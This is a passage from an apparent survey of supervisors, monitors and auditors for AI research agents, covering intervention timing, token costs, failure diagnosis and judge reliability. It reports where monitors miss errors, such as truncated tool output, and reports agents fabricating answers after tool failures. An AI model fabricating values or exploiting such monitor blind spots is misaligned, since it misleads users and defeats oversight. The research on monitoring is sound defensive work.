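The experiment's main limitation is the source of its feedback. Experts listed what a good report should contain, a judge compared the report with that list, and GPT-4.1 wrote its advice from the results. The judge then graded the revision against the same list. A working supervisor has the question, the plan and the memory, but nobody tells it which facts are missing. The gains of 8 to 15 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a supervisor would achieve in practice, much like the results Huang and colleagues obtained using the correct answers.

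The rubric's role is especially clear in the GPT-4.1 results, because the same model ran the agent and wrote the feedback. The agent gained 0.09 points when it reviewed its own report, and 11.42 points when it received feedback written with access to the graded rubric. Access to the rubric and the judge's explanations probably accounts for much of the difference. The self-reflection prompt also gave less guidance, as it was only one sentence long. A prompt that told the agent to list the report's gaps before revising might have done better.

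Some of the feedback did not need a rubric, however. The deepfake question asked for "specific benchmark performance metrics" and the key provisions of the laws, and the CME question asked for figures from two particular quarters. A supervisor could have compared the first reports with the questions and noticed that these were missing. It would have had more trouble with requirements that appear only in the rubric. To measure how much of the gain remains without the rubric, an experiment would need a third condition, in which a separate model diagnoses the report using only the question and the agent's notes.

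A weaker diagnosis would also have to make up for the damage from rewriting. Each time GPT-4.1 revised its first report, it lost about three satisfied criteria per task, with or without feedback. Revisions guided by self-reflection satisfied about three others, and those guided by rubric-based feedback satisfied between seven and eight. A supervisor that orders a complete rewrite therefore has to find more than three real gaps that the agent can fill to improve the report.

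## When the supervisor steps in, and what it costs

Interrupting an agent mid-task can destroy good work, just as rewriting a finished report can. A supervisor that checks often can catch errors early, but each check uses tokens and time and may divert an agent that was on the right track.

### Every update, fixed intervals or a trigger

TimelineReasoner's Supervisor inspects the draft after every merge, and Station's agents stop for a review every 50 ticks. Other systems call the supervisor only when there is a sign of trouble. The trigger can be a simple rule, such as one that responds to a tool's error message, or an early alarm from a trained auditor.

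Suppose the agent working on Orrin Ferries writes a false note about Ana Lind in its third step. A check after every update could catch the note at once, while with a check every eight steps, the note could affect five more steps first. A trigger that reacts to error messages would never catch it, because the search worked and produced no error message.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out when stepping in does more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

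*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. This put the threshold at 82%, so intervention was expected to help. In the full test it did, but only by 2.8 points. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the same agent failed only 43% of the time, and every version of the intervention lowered its score. All three agents in the study also did worse with intervention on a sample of 30 GAIA tasks.

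The model that decided when to intervene was good at predicting failure. Given a step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on HotPotQA the agent scored 51.0% with this model, 49.0% with equally frequent interventions at random moments, and 57.0% with no interventions. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded if left alone. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found that models acting as teachers also stepped in early and often, even when the student would have got the answer right, while human teachers waited longer.

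These interventions either undid the agent's last action or warned it that it would probably fail, without diagnosing the problem. A supervisor that names a defect may do less damage, but a more detailed warning doesn't guarantee this. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation, one agent's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but another's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

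*Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026) directly compared fixed and triggered timing on questions that test for social bias. Intervening at a fixed interval lowered accuracy on questions with a clear answer. Intervening only when the reasoning showed signs of trouble recovered most of that loss and reduced interventions per question from 1.00 to 0.60.

### SupervisorAgent: triggers and interventions

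*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, which combines triggers with a regular check. It oversees a team in which a manager agent hands tasks to sub-agents, and it watches the agents' exchanges with each other, their tools and their memory. After each step, program code looks for the following triggers in order, without calling a model.

| Trigger | What the supervisor can do |
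|---|---|
| A sub-agent delivers its final report | Condense the report for the manager |
| A tool or a piece of code returns an error | Correct the result, give guidance, or send another agent to verify a fact |
| The agent reaches an eighth step, or its last five tool calls are identical | Approve the current course or give guidance |
| A result is longer than 3,000 characters | Shorten it |

The eighth-step check is the setting used for GAIA. When a trigger fires, a model reads the overall task, the agent's own sub-task and its recent steps. If the agent seems to be wasting effort, the model also reads the whole team's record. The model is instructed to leave an agent alone when it is close to finishing, for example on page 10 of a 13-page table.

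SupervisorAgent has a narrower role than TimelineReasoner's supervisor. It reads the trajectory, but none of its triggers is specific to coverage gaps, conflicting dates or memory. If an agent loaded the outdated note that lists Lind as chief executive, only the eighth-step check might catch it, because the note would cause no error and would be too short to need condensing.

To shorten a web page, the supervisor removes styling and scripts but keeps the text and links. For plain text, it condenses the sentences but keeps names, numbers and dates. The model that does this isn't given the question, which is meant to keep it from discarding details that matter later. But when it shortens a sub-agent's report, it is given the manager's request.

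One GAIA question shows a photo of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat appears in a story that the manufacturer's website added on 8 December 2022. The agent was paging through an 82-page blog when SupervisorAgent told it to search for the date. The agent found the story, and the supervisor cut the sub-agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, keeping the answer, bacon. Without the supervisor, the team sent out three sub-agents in turn and gave up, but it was looking for stories from the wrong brand, RC Pets instead of Ruffwear. No intervention in the published log identified the brand, so the supervised team may have started with the right one by luck.

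### Tokens, time and accuracy on GAIA

Lin and colleagues report an average token saving of about 36% on GAIA, but this figure leaves out the supervisor's tokens. With those included, the saving was 29.7% when each system had one attempt per question, 16.6% with two and 26.5% with three, or about 24% on average. The saving varied mostly because the unsupervised system's use ranged from 467,000 to 528,000 tokens per question, while the supervised system's stayed between 370,000 and 390,000.

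Running time rose 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds per question. A system can save tokens and still be slower, because the agent has to wait for each supervisor call. Not every supervised system saves tokens. TimelineReasoner, for example, used more than CHRONOS.

The ablation removed one type of intervention at a time. The counts of correct answers below follow from the published percentages for 165 questions.

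| Version | Correct answers | Net token saving | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 84 | | 234 |
| Full SupervisorAgent | 84 | 29.7% | 321 |
| Without error correction | 79 | 32.9% | 281 |
| Without guidance | 80 | 31.1% | 272 |
| Without shortening | 82 | 16.0% | 236 |

Shortening accounts for nearly half of the token saving and, by this comparison, almost all of the added time. The rest of the saving presumably comes from ending loops and failed attempts sooner. That remaining saving is less certain because the unsupervised system's token use varied by almost as much between settings.

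With error correction included, the full system answered as many questions correctly as the system with no supervisor, getting two more right at the hardest level and two fewer at the middle level. Without error correction, it answered five fewer questions correctly. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that error correction is necessary, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, error correction mainly made up for harm done by the other interventions, because the version without it scored below the unsupervised system. On GAIA as a whole, the evidence for SupervisorAgent is therefore about cost rather than accuracy.

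The results look better on the 30 questions that used the most tokens, ten from each level. On these, SupervisorAgent halved token use and raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 14. But if the researchers chose the questions by their token use in the unsupervised runs, some of the reduction would have appeared in any second run, because a question that uses unusually many tokens once tends to use fewer the next time.

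Shortening can also remove something the agent needs. Accuracy fell slightly on a programming test and a reading test, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the supervisor sometimes compressed too much. They also found that agents use material that looks useless, such as page structure and signs that a text has been cut off. Without such a sign, an agent can mistake part of a page for the whole page.

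### Yunque DeepResearch: pruning failed attempts

*Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (Cai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Supervisor that watches for malformed tool calls, repeated outputs and loops. When it detects one of these, it interrupts the agent and prompts it to work out what went wrong. The system then deletes the recent failed steps from the context, and the agent tries again with a revised plan or conclusion. Because the agent diagnoses its own failure, the process is closer to self-reflection than to outside feedback, although the Supervisor decides when it happens.

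With Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, removing the Supervisor lowered every score. The last column shows the results for a plain agent with basic tools.

| Test | Full system | Without the Supervisor | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 78.6% | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| BrowseComp | 62.5% | 58.1% | 52.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 75.9% | 65.4% | 67.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 51.7% | 50.5% | 45.8% |

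Removing the Supervisor lowered scores on GAIA and on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of Chinese web search, and these losses are among the largest for any supervisor in this field. But without its Supervisor, the system did worse than the plain agent on both tests, so some of the problems the Supervisor repairs may come from the system's extra parts, such as failed calls to sub-agents. On GAIA, removing the Supervisor lowered the score by 8.7 points, while the full system beat the plain agent by only 4.8.

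The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of interrupting the agent from the effect of deleting its failed steps. Deleting failed steps keeps bad text out of later reasoning, but the agent may then repeat a search because it no longer sees that the search failed. VeriTrace avoids this by keeping a record of the searches it has tried. Cai and colleagues did not measure tokens or running time systematically, so it is unknown whether the shorter context saves enough of either to offset the extra calls.

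A published example shows how hard loops are to recognise. The agent had to identify a podcast from clues in a doctoral thesis. By round 5 it had run five queries, and in round 11 or 12 it ran the same five again. The log marks both searches as successful and shows no interruption, although it may leave out interruptions because it is meant to illustrate the memory. SupervisorAgent's rule about identical calls would have missed the repetition too, since the agent ran other searches in between.

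### A fast monitor and a slow one

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, test a trigger that doesn't depend on visible errors. A fast monitor compares how mixed the evidence is with how unsure the agent is. After each search it sorts the top five documents into groups with similar content and calculates the searching entropy from the share *p*ᵢ of the evidence in each group:

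SE = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

If all five documents fall into one group, SE is 0. If they split three to two and count equally, it is about 0.67. The monitor also calculates the reasoning entropy, RE, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token as it writes out its reasoning. Successful past runs show how much uncertainty to expect for a given mix of evidence:

expected RE = *a* × SE + *b*

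The monitor raises an alarm when RE is more than two standard deviations from its expected value, so it can flag an agent that is confident when its sources disagree or unsure when they agree.

This should help if three pages name Lind as chief executive, two name Tomas Berg, and the agent is confident that Lind is correct. But the monitor groups documents by similarity of content, so it may put all articles about the company's leadership in one group, which would make the evidence look consistent. The monitor would also flag nothing if all five pages contained the same error and the agent confidently accepted it.

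An alarm triggers a slow monitor, a critic model that compares the current step with two similar steps from successful past runs and two from failed ones, decides whether there is an error, and suggests a correction. Sun and colleagues compared this design with a critic that runs at every step. The table gives the number of correct answers on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus.

| Version | Tongyi DeepResearch | MiroThinker | Qwen3-30B |
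|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 51 | 21 | 5 |
| Critic at every step | 55 | 24 | 22 |
| Fast and slow monitors | 62 | 26 | 29 |
| The same, without past examples | 53 | 23 | 23 |
| The same, without searching entropy | 57 | 24 | 25 |

Running the critic at every step added 12% to 22% to the running time, while the triggered design added 3% to 7%. Without the past examples, the triggered critic was about as accurate as the one that ran at every step. The trigger seems mainly to save time, and the examples seem to account for most of the extra accuracy. This pattern is tentative because several of the differences are only two or three questions. On GAIA, running the critic at every step slightly lowered the scores of both specialised research agents, while the triggered design raised them by 1.6 and 5.5 points.

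### When a tool returns half a table

Most of these triggers depend on something looking wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what happens when a tool fails and the agent may not notice. They gave four agents 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, refused permissions, locked databases and truncated data. A model judge compared each final answer with the known correct one, labelling it fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

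In one task, the agent had to add up revenue across all the rows of a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message, so the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Its arithmetic was right, and every number it used came from a real row.

Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with truncated data, more than with any other fault. When the system refused permission to read a file, they usually admitted that they had failed, and they fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs. To check that the content of the tool's response caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

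### What the monitor catches and misses

The monitor in this study works in two stages. After the first error, a model reviews each later step and can tell the agent to stop retrying, look for another source or report the failure. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and, where possible, recalculates totals and averages from the retrieved rows. A model then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

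Kaynar and colleagues had first asked a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so they moved most of the final check into code. They also tested replacing the monitor with a short instruction never to invent a value.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
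| Honesty instruction only | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without the check for the right question | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The honesty instruction achieved more than half of the monitor's reduction in fabricated answers with almost no overhead, but only the monitor helped agents find the right answer. The monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, compared with the agent's 11 steps. The study does not report token use or running time.

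Neither remedy helped much with truncated data. The monitor reduced fabricated answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the instruction left them at about 40%. In the revenue example, no error appears, so the step-by-step review never starts. Both code checks would also pass, because the retrieved rows do add up to $32,000. The monitor took no action in 224 of the 324 supervised runs with this fault.

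A supervisor could look for missing data directly, for example by comparing the number of rows retrieved with the number in the database table. On the web, it could check whether a list continues on another page or whether a source gives a total. Without such a check, a research agent that reads only the first page of a ferry company's ship register could undercount the fleet while citing a genuine source.

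### Would the stronger model do better alone?

The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the four agents. Kaynar and colleagues did not test Sonnet 4.6 as an agent, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

The results for individual agents support this suspicion. With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B. It rose from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4 but fell from 63% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the average for the two better agents hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4 without a monitor did better than Llama-3.1-70B with one, so someone who could choose the agent would have gained more by replacing the Llama model than by supervising it.

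*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison, between taking a stronger model's advice and using that model alone, on a different task. Its agents answered questions that required facts from several passages, and could ask a critic for advice up to three times. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 21.6% of the questions correctly alone and 29.1% with advice from the much larger Kimi K3, which scored 38.6% alone. When the agents had to search Wikipedia for the evidence, Qwen3-4B scored 10.4% alone and 19.2% with advice, while Kimi K3 scored 20.1% alone. Advice therefore closed less than half of the gap between the two models in the first setting and nearly all of it in the second.

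But a good adviser doesn't have to be the stronger model. Polezhaev and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to give advice, rewarding it when the agent then answered correctly. With this critic, the small agent scored 46.9% in the first setting, above Kimi K3 alone, and Kimi K3 improved to 51.0%. They had trained the critic on the same kind of question, and its benefit was smaller and less consistent on other tasks. The agents also had to request the advice, which an agent with half a table would have no reason to do.

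## What goes wrong in long searches, and whether an auditor can find it

Many failed runs contain no error message or repeated search that would trigger a supervisor. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled the causes of 1,243 failed searches and built an auditor that tries to identify them from the trajectory alone.

### Six causes of failure

The searches come from eight open-weight models answering questions from five tests of difficult web research. The agents could only search and open pages. Failed runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, and three quarters of that text came from the tools. Each failed run has a single label for the cause of its failure.

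| Cause | What the agent did | Share of failures | Median position of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Settled on an answer too early, dropped a good one or failed to compare them | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for the decisive evidence | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that breaks a condition in the question | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a snippet or a weak source without checking it | 16.5% | 59% |
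| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or role | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, for no more specific reason | 3.0% | 100% |

The last column gives how far through the trajectory the error came.

In one example of constraint neglect, an agent was asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes. The agent noticed at the start that 1729, a famous sum of two cubes in two ways, is not itself a cube. About 20 messages later, it decided that quiz writers use "cube number" loosely, and it eventually answered 1729. Its further searches had mostly returned more numbers like 1729. A supervisor that compared the answer with the question could have caught the mistake, but an order to keep searching would not have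 helped.

### Labelling the decisive step

Liang and colleagues ran 3,500 searches, and a model judged 1,674 of the answers wrong. Four of the researchers then looked for the decisive step in each failed run. They defined it as the earliest decision that established the failure, where a better decision could still have led to the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 first suggested where the error might be and what caused it, and a researcher then confirmed, changed or rejected the suggestion.

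Only one person labelled each run, so we don't know how often two people would choose the same cause. They would probably disagree fairly often. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failure has a single decisive step and allows several valid explanations for it.

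The researchers also discarded 431 of the 1,674 failures, some because the question was flawed or the answer was acceptable, and others because several errors were equally serious. They also left out runs that failed because the search engine returned nothing or the pages would not load, which lowers the share of failures due to coverage gaps. But even if all 431 had been coverage gaps, that share would be only 43% of the total.

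### Missing evidence as a cause and as a result

Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures. In 25% of the failed runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved, and in most of those runs the agent had already retrieved it when it made the decisive error.

In the other 75%, the exact answer never appeared. The label records the earliest cause, and an agent that commits to the wrong candidate usually stops looking for the right one. Even among the runs labelled candidate mismanagement, the correct answer appeared in only 35.6%. This may explain why Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that about half to two thirds of failed runs on BrowseComp-Plus never reached a decisive document. The 22.8% figure counts only the runs that went wrong because the agent did not look in the right place, and many more ended without the evidence.

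In one of these runs, Kimi-K2.6 had to identify a person from clues about an interview, online abuse and a marriage. A snippet from a crossword website mentioned a South Sudanese economist, so the agent looked for economists who fitted that description. It found one and searched for that economist's marriage and interviews without securely confirming the clues, but this was the wrong person. A supervisor with a list of requirements would correctly report that several clues lacked evidence. If it then ordered more searches about the same economist, the agent would keep researching the wrong person. The supervisor would need to tell the agent to discard the snippet and search for the clues again without assuming who the person was.

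### What changes when agents search more

The agents' median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. The correlation between the number of calls and the share of failures they caused was −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. For the agents that searched most, candidate mismanagement and constraint neglect together caused more than half of the failures.

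Liang and colleagues interpret this as a limit on what more searching can achieve, because more searching moves failures to a later stage instead of removing them. But their figures are shares of failed runs, and the share of failures from a given cause can rise while their number falls. Suppose one agent fails 60 of 100 questions, 18 through coverage gaps, and a more thorough agent fails 40, 7 through coverage gaps. Other causes then account for 70% of the first agent's failures and 83% of the second's, but the number of those failures drops from 42 to 33. The comparison also covers only eight agents, which run on different models, so it cannot show that searching more makes an agent worse at using what it finds.

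A supervisor that only orders more searches can do little for an agent that already searches a lot, because the agent has few coverage gaps left to fix. Across all eight agents, less than a quarter of failures began as coverage gaps. TimelineReasoner's three checks all lead to further searches, so a research supervisor built the same way could not directly fix a neglected constraint.

The supervisor needs to give different orders for the other causes. For candidate mismanagement, it could make the agent list the plausible answers and test each one against every condition. For a claim based on a snippet, it could tell the agent to open the original page. For constraint neglect, it should check the answer just before the agent submits it, since half of these errors occur in the last sixth of the run.

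### Three audits of the same run

SearchAuditor receives the question, the wrong answer and the complete trajectory. It knows that the answer is wrong but not what the right one is, and it cannot search the web. Three calls to the same model audit the run separately:

- The holistic audit reads the whole trajectory and gives a diagnosis without following a set procedure.
- The backward audit splits the question into conditions and marks each as supported, violated or unverified. It traces the violated and unverified conditions back to the earliest decision that mishandled them.
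- The forward audit sketches what a competent search would do, then reads the agent's decisions in order until it reaches the one that set the run on the wrong path.

In the 1729 example, an auditor working backward should find that the answer is not a cube, then look for the point where the agent stopped requiring one. An auditor working forward should reach the same point, where the agent reinterprets the wording.

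A fourth call, the adjudicator, compares the three reports with the original messages around each proposed step. It chooses one step and one cause, and can accept one report over the other two if the evidence supports it. A final call writes two to four instructions for repairing the search without giving the answer.

### How often the auditor is right

Liang and colleagues compared SearchAuditor with four other methods. Three come from Zhang, Yin and colleagues: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until an error appears, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contains the error. The fourth, AgentRx, checks the run for violations of rules derived from the task and the tools. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5 as the auditing model, as percentages of all 1,243 runs.

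| Method | Exact step | Cause | Cause, and step within the accepted range | The same, with an adequate repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 38.3 | 52.0 | 32.9 | 26.6 |
| Step by step | 31.3 | 46.9 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| Halving the log | 39.0 | 46.7 | 29.4 | 24.5 |
| AgentRx | 36.9 | 50.9 | 32.7 | 17.7 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9 | 54.8 | 38.1 | 32.3 |

The accepted range is the short stretch of messages that the annotator considered defensible. SearchAuditor identifies the right cause in just over half of the runs, compared with 27% for always answering "candidate mismanagement". It beats a single reading of the whole log by only 2.8 points on the cause. This lead is similar with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, so it is probably real, but most of the benefit is in finding the step. SearchAuditor takes 214 seconds per run, compared with 39 for the single reading, and uses four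 times as many input tokens.

An ablation on 300 runs suggests that using different audit procedures helps. Replacing the three different audits with three holistic ones reduced the rate of locating the exact step from 49.0% to 46.0%, and replacing the adjudicator with a vote reduced it to 44.3%. Differences of this size are weak evidence with so few runs.

A better test is whether the diagnosis helps the agent. Liang and colleagues took 213 questions that Kimi-K2.6 had answered incorrectly in another benchmark, cut each run off at the step diagnosed as decisive, added the repair instructions and let the agent continue. This corrected 37 answers. A fresh run with no advice corrected 20, a general hint to reconsider at the same step corrected 12, and repairs from the single reading of the whole log corrected 9. A poor diagnosis was therefore worse than starting again, probably because the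 agent kept the misleading material from its earlier steps.

The repairs raised Kimi-K2.6's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 34.0% to 45.1%, but only because the researchers already knew which answers were wrong. In practice, a supervisor would also have to audit correct runs, and might cause the agent to abandon some right answers.

### AgentForesight: deciding during the run

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train an auditor for this harder task. After every step, the auditor reads the run so far, without seeing its outcome, and either lets it continue or raises an alarm. When it raises an alarm, it identifies the decisive step, the agent responsible and what went wrong.

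Training it requires successful runs as well as failures. The training and test data, AFTraj-2K, consist of 2,272 runs by teams of agents on mathematics, coding, and questions from GAIA and HotpotQA. Of these, 1,114 failed and 1,158 are "safe", meaning that the answer is correct and further checks found no tool errors or steps that strayed from the goal. The researchers produced about two thirds of the failures by planting an error in a successful run and confirming that the run then failed, so they knew the decisive step. For the rest, GPT-5.4 proposed candidates for that step in five separate calls, and the researchers accepted one only if at least two of three checking calls fully agreed. *PrefixGuard* (2026) avoids labelling the decisive step by training a warning monitor only on whether each run eventually succeeded.

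The auditor, AgentForesight-7B, is a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained in two stages. In the first stage, the model sees pairs of partial runs that differ by one step. One stops just before the decisive error, where the right verdict is to continue. The other includes the error, where the right verdict is an alarm. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct verdict, for naming the right agent and for coming close to the right step. If the labelled step is *k* and the model names step *j*, the reward for the step is

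exp(−(*j* − *k*)² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for an exact match and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by σ.

### Scores on AFTraj-2K and Who&When

The main score combines missed errors and unnecessary alarms:

Exact-F1 = 2 × exact steps named / (failed runs + alarms)

On a held-out part of AFTraj-2K with 163 failed runs, AgentForesight-7B raised 129 alarms and identified the exact step 97 times, for a score of 66.4%. The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6%, and the untrained Qwen model scored 21.1%. The lead is smaller, 48.7% to 41.8%, on the part closest to web research, which includes the GAIA and HotpotQA questions. Those runs are also short, averaging about 8 turns, while a typical failure in the SearchAuditor data has 73 messages.

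On Who&When, which AgentForesight-7B had not seen in training, it reportedly identified the decisive step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1, which suggests that each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, GPT-4.1 may have found about as many decisive steps, and AgentForesight-7B would have the higher percentage because it raised fewer alarms.

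For the same reason, the scores are not comparable with the original results on Who&When. In those results, GPT-4o read finished logs and, with the best method, found the exact step 14.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps).

### Horwich and Bolton

In one published example, a manager agent sent a question to a search agent. At step 3 the search agent returned Horwich, when the correct answer was Bolton, and the manager passed the error on to the final answer. Three models audited the run, and none placed the error at step 3. Gemini 3 Flash placed it at step 2, where the manager was still planning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the whole run and labeled it safe. AgentForesight-7B attributed the error to the search agent but placed it at step 5.

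Zhang, Zhu and colleagues present this as a success, although they place the error at step 3. The auditor identified the right agent but apparently not the right step. The mistake is also hard to see when it happens, because a search result naming the wrong town looks much like one naming the right town. An auditor may have to look up the claim to find such an error, which AgentForesight-7B cannot do.

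### False alarms and late alarms

An auditor can often avoid a false alarm by waiting, but then its correct alarms come later. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent working on Orrin Ferries wrongly notes that Ana Lind was still chief executive in September 2023. In 70 runs it checks the claim at the next step and corrects it, and in the other 30 it carries on. An auditor that raises an alarm at once catches all 30 failures on time but interrupts 70 runs that needed no help. If it waits one step, it avoids those 70 interruptions but catches the 30 failures one step late.

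One of AgentForesight-7B's false alarms fits this pattern. In a mathematics run, a tool reported that 13 did not equal the expected answer of 11, and the auditor raised an alarm. At the next step, the agent worked through the problem again and got 11.

The counts below, which follow from the published percentages, show that the two auditors strike different balances.

| Outcome | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
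|---|---|---|
| *163 failed runs* | | |
| Alarm before the decisive error | 3 | 43 |
| Alarm at the decisive error | 50 | 68 |
| Alarm one turn later | 44 | 22 |
| Alarm more than one turn later | 28 | 9 |
| No alarm | 38 | 21 |
| *169 safe runs* | | |
| False alarm | 4 | 73 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised more alarms exactly on time, but it also interrupted 43% of the safe runs. The main score does not penalize AgentForesight-7B's delays, because an auditor gets full credit for naming the right step even if it raises the alarm several turns later.

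As Vasudev and colleagues' threshold implies, false alarms matter more when failures are rare. If one run in five fails, these rates would give about 19 false alarms per 1,000 runs for AgentForesight-7B and 346 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also raise about 22 more alarms on time. Whether the extra timely alarms justify the extra false ones depends on what an alarm does. An unnecessary order to check one source wastes little, while an unnecessary order to restart the run could destroy good work. Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others, since one extra web search wastes little but an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

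Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the 163 failed runs by having the responsible agent redo the step the auditor flagged, with the diagnosis in hand. This fixed 107 runs (66%) with AgentForesight-7B and 98 (60%) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both rates are far higher than the 17% SearchAuditor achieved with Kimi-K2.6, but many of these runs had succeeded before the researchers planted an error, so removing the error could be enough to fix them. The researchers did not test redoing the step without a diagnosis or measure how false alarms would affect the safe runs.

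### Why diagnosis is easier after the run

*CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditors, separates audits of a plan before the run, a partial run and a finished run, because each gives the auditor different information. In a finished run, the auditor can see which early claims the agent relied on, which ones it later corrected and which conditions it never checked. In a partial run, the agent may not have reached an unchecked condition yet. Coverage gaps are especially hard to judge early, because the agent may still search for the missing evidence.

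SearchAuditor also has the advantage of being told that the run failed, so it only has to locate the error. AgentForesight's experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. AgentDebug, one of the methods compared, read complete runs without being told which had failed. It scored 9.6%, less than half the same untrained model's score when auditing the runs step by step. The two used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but seeing the whole run was clearly not enough.

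A research supervisor could get much of the benefit of hindsight by auditing the full trajectory just before the agent submits its answer. It would still not know whether the answer was wrong, but it could see every step and order a repair. Waiting that long wastes work, since 45% of the tool calls in the failed runs that Liang and colleagues studied came after the decisive error. An earlier audit could prevent some of those calls, but the supervisor would have less evidence.

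## How far the auditor's own judgement can be trusted

SearchAuditor identified the right cause of a failed search in only 55% of runs. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler ability and found that models often failed to give a piece of research a lower score when it contained a known defect.

### Planted defects

The team started with trajectories and reports from capable research agents. A language model edited only one step or passage of each to introduce a specific defect. Two annotators confirmed that the edited version had the defect and the original did not. This produced 472 pairs. Each of four judge models scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. The table shows their success rates in per cent.

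| Planted defect | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning* | | | | | |
| Shallow review of earlier results | 40 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 57.5 |
| Repeated searches | 29 | 41.4 | 20.7 | 37.9 | 48.3 |
| Invented or ignored evidence | 71 | 33.8 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 38.0 |
| *Tool use* | | | | | |
| Wrong tool | 11 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
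| Wrong search terms or irrelevant results | 67 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 59.7 | 28.4 |
| Claim that the retrieved source does not support | 54 | 37.0 | 51.9 | 46.3 | 24.1 |
| *Final report* | | | | | |
| Missing or off-topic content | 58 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 39.7 | 43.1 |
| Invented, unsupported or wrongly cited claims | 83 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 51.8 | 43.4 |
| Poor expression | 30 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Incoherence, including contradictions | 29 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 55.2 | 65.5 |

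Most of these judges noticed a wrong tool fairly easily, but problems with evidence were much harder to detect. Coverage gaps count as missing content, a category where none of the four judges scored above 43.1%. Temporal contradictions are not reported separately. GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the four on reasoning defects but the worst on tool use, so a model's general ability is a weak guide to how well it will supervise.

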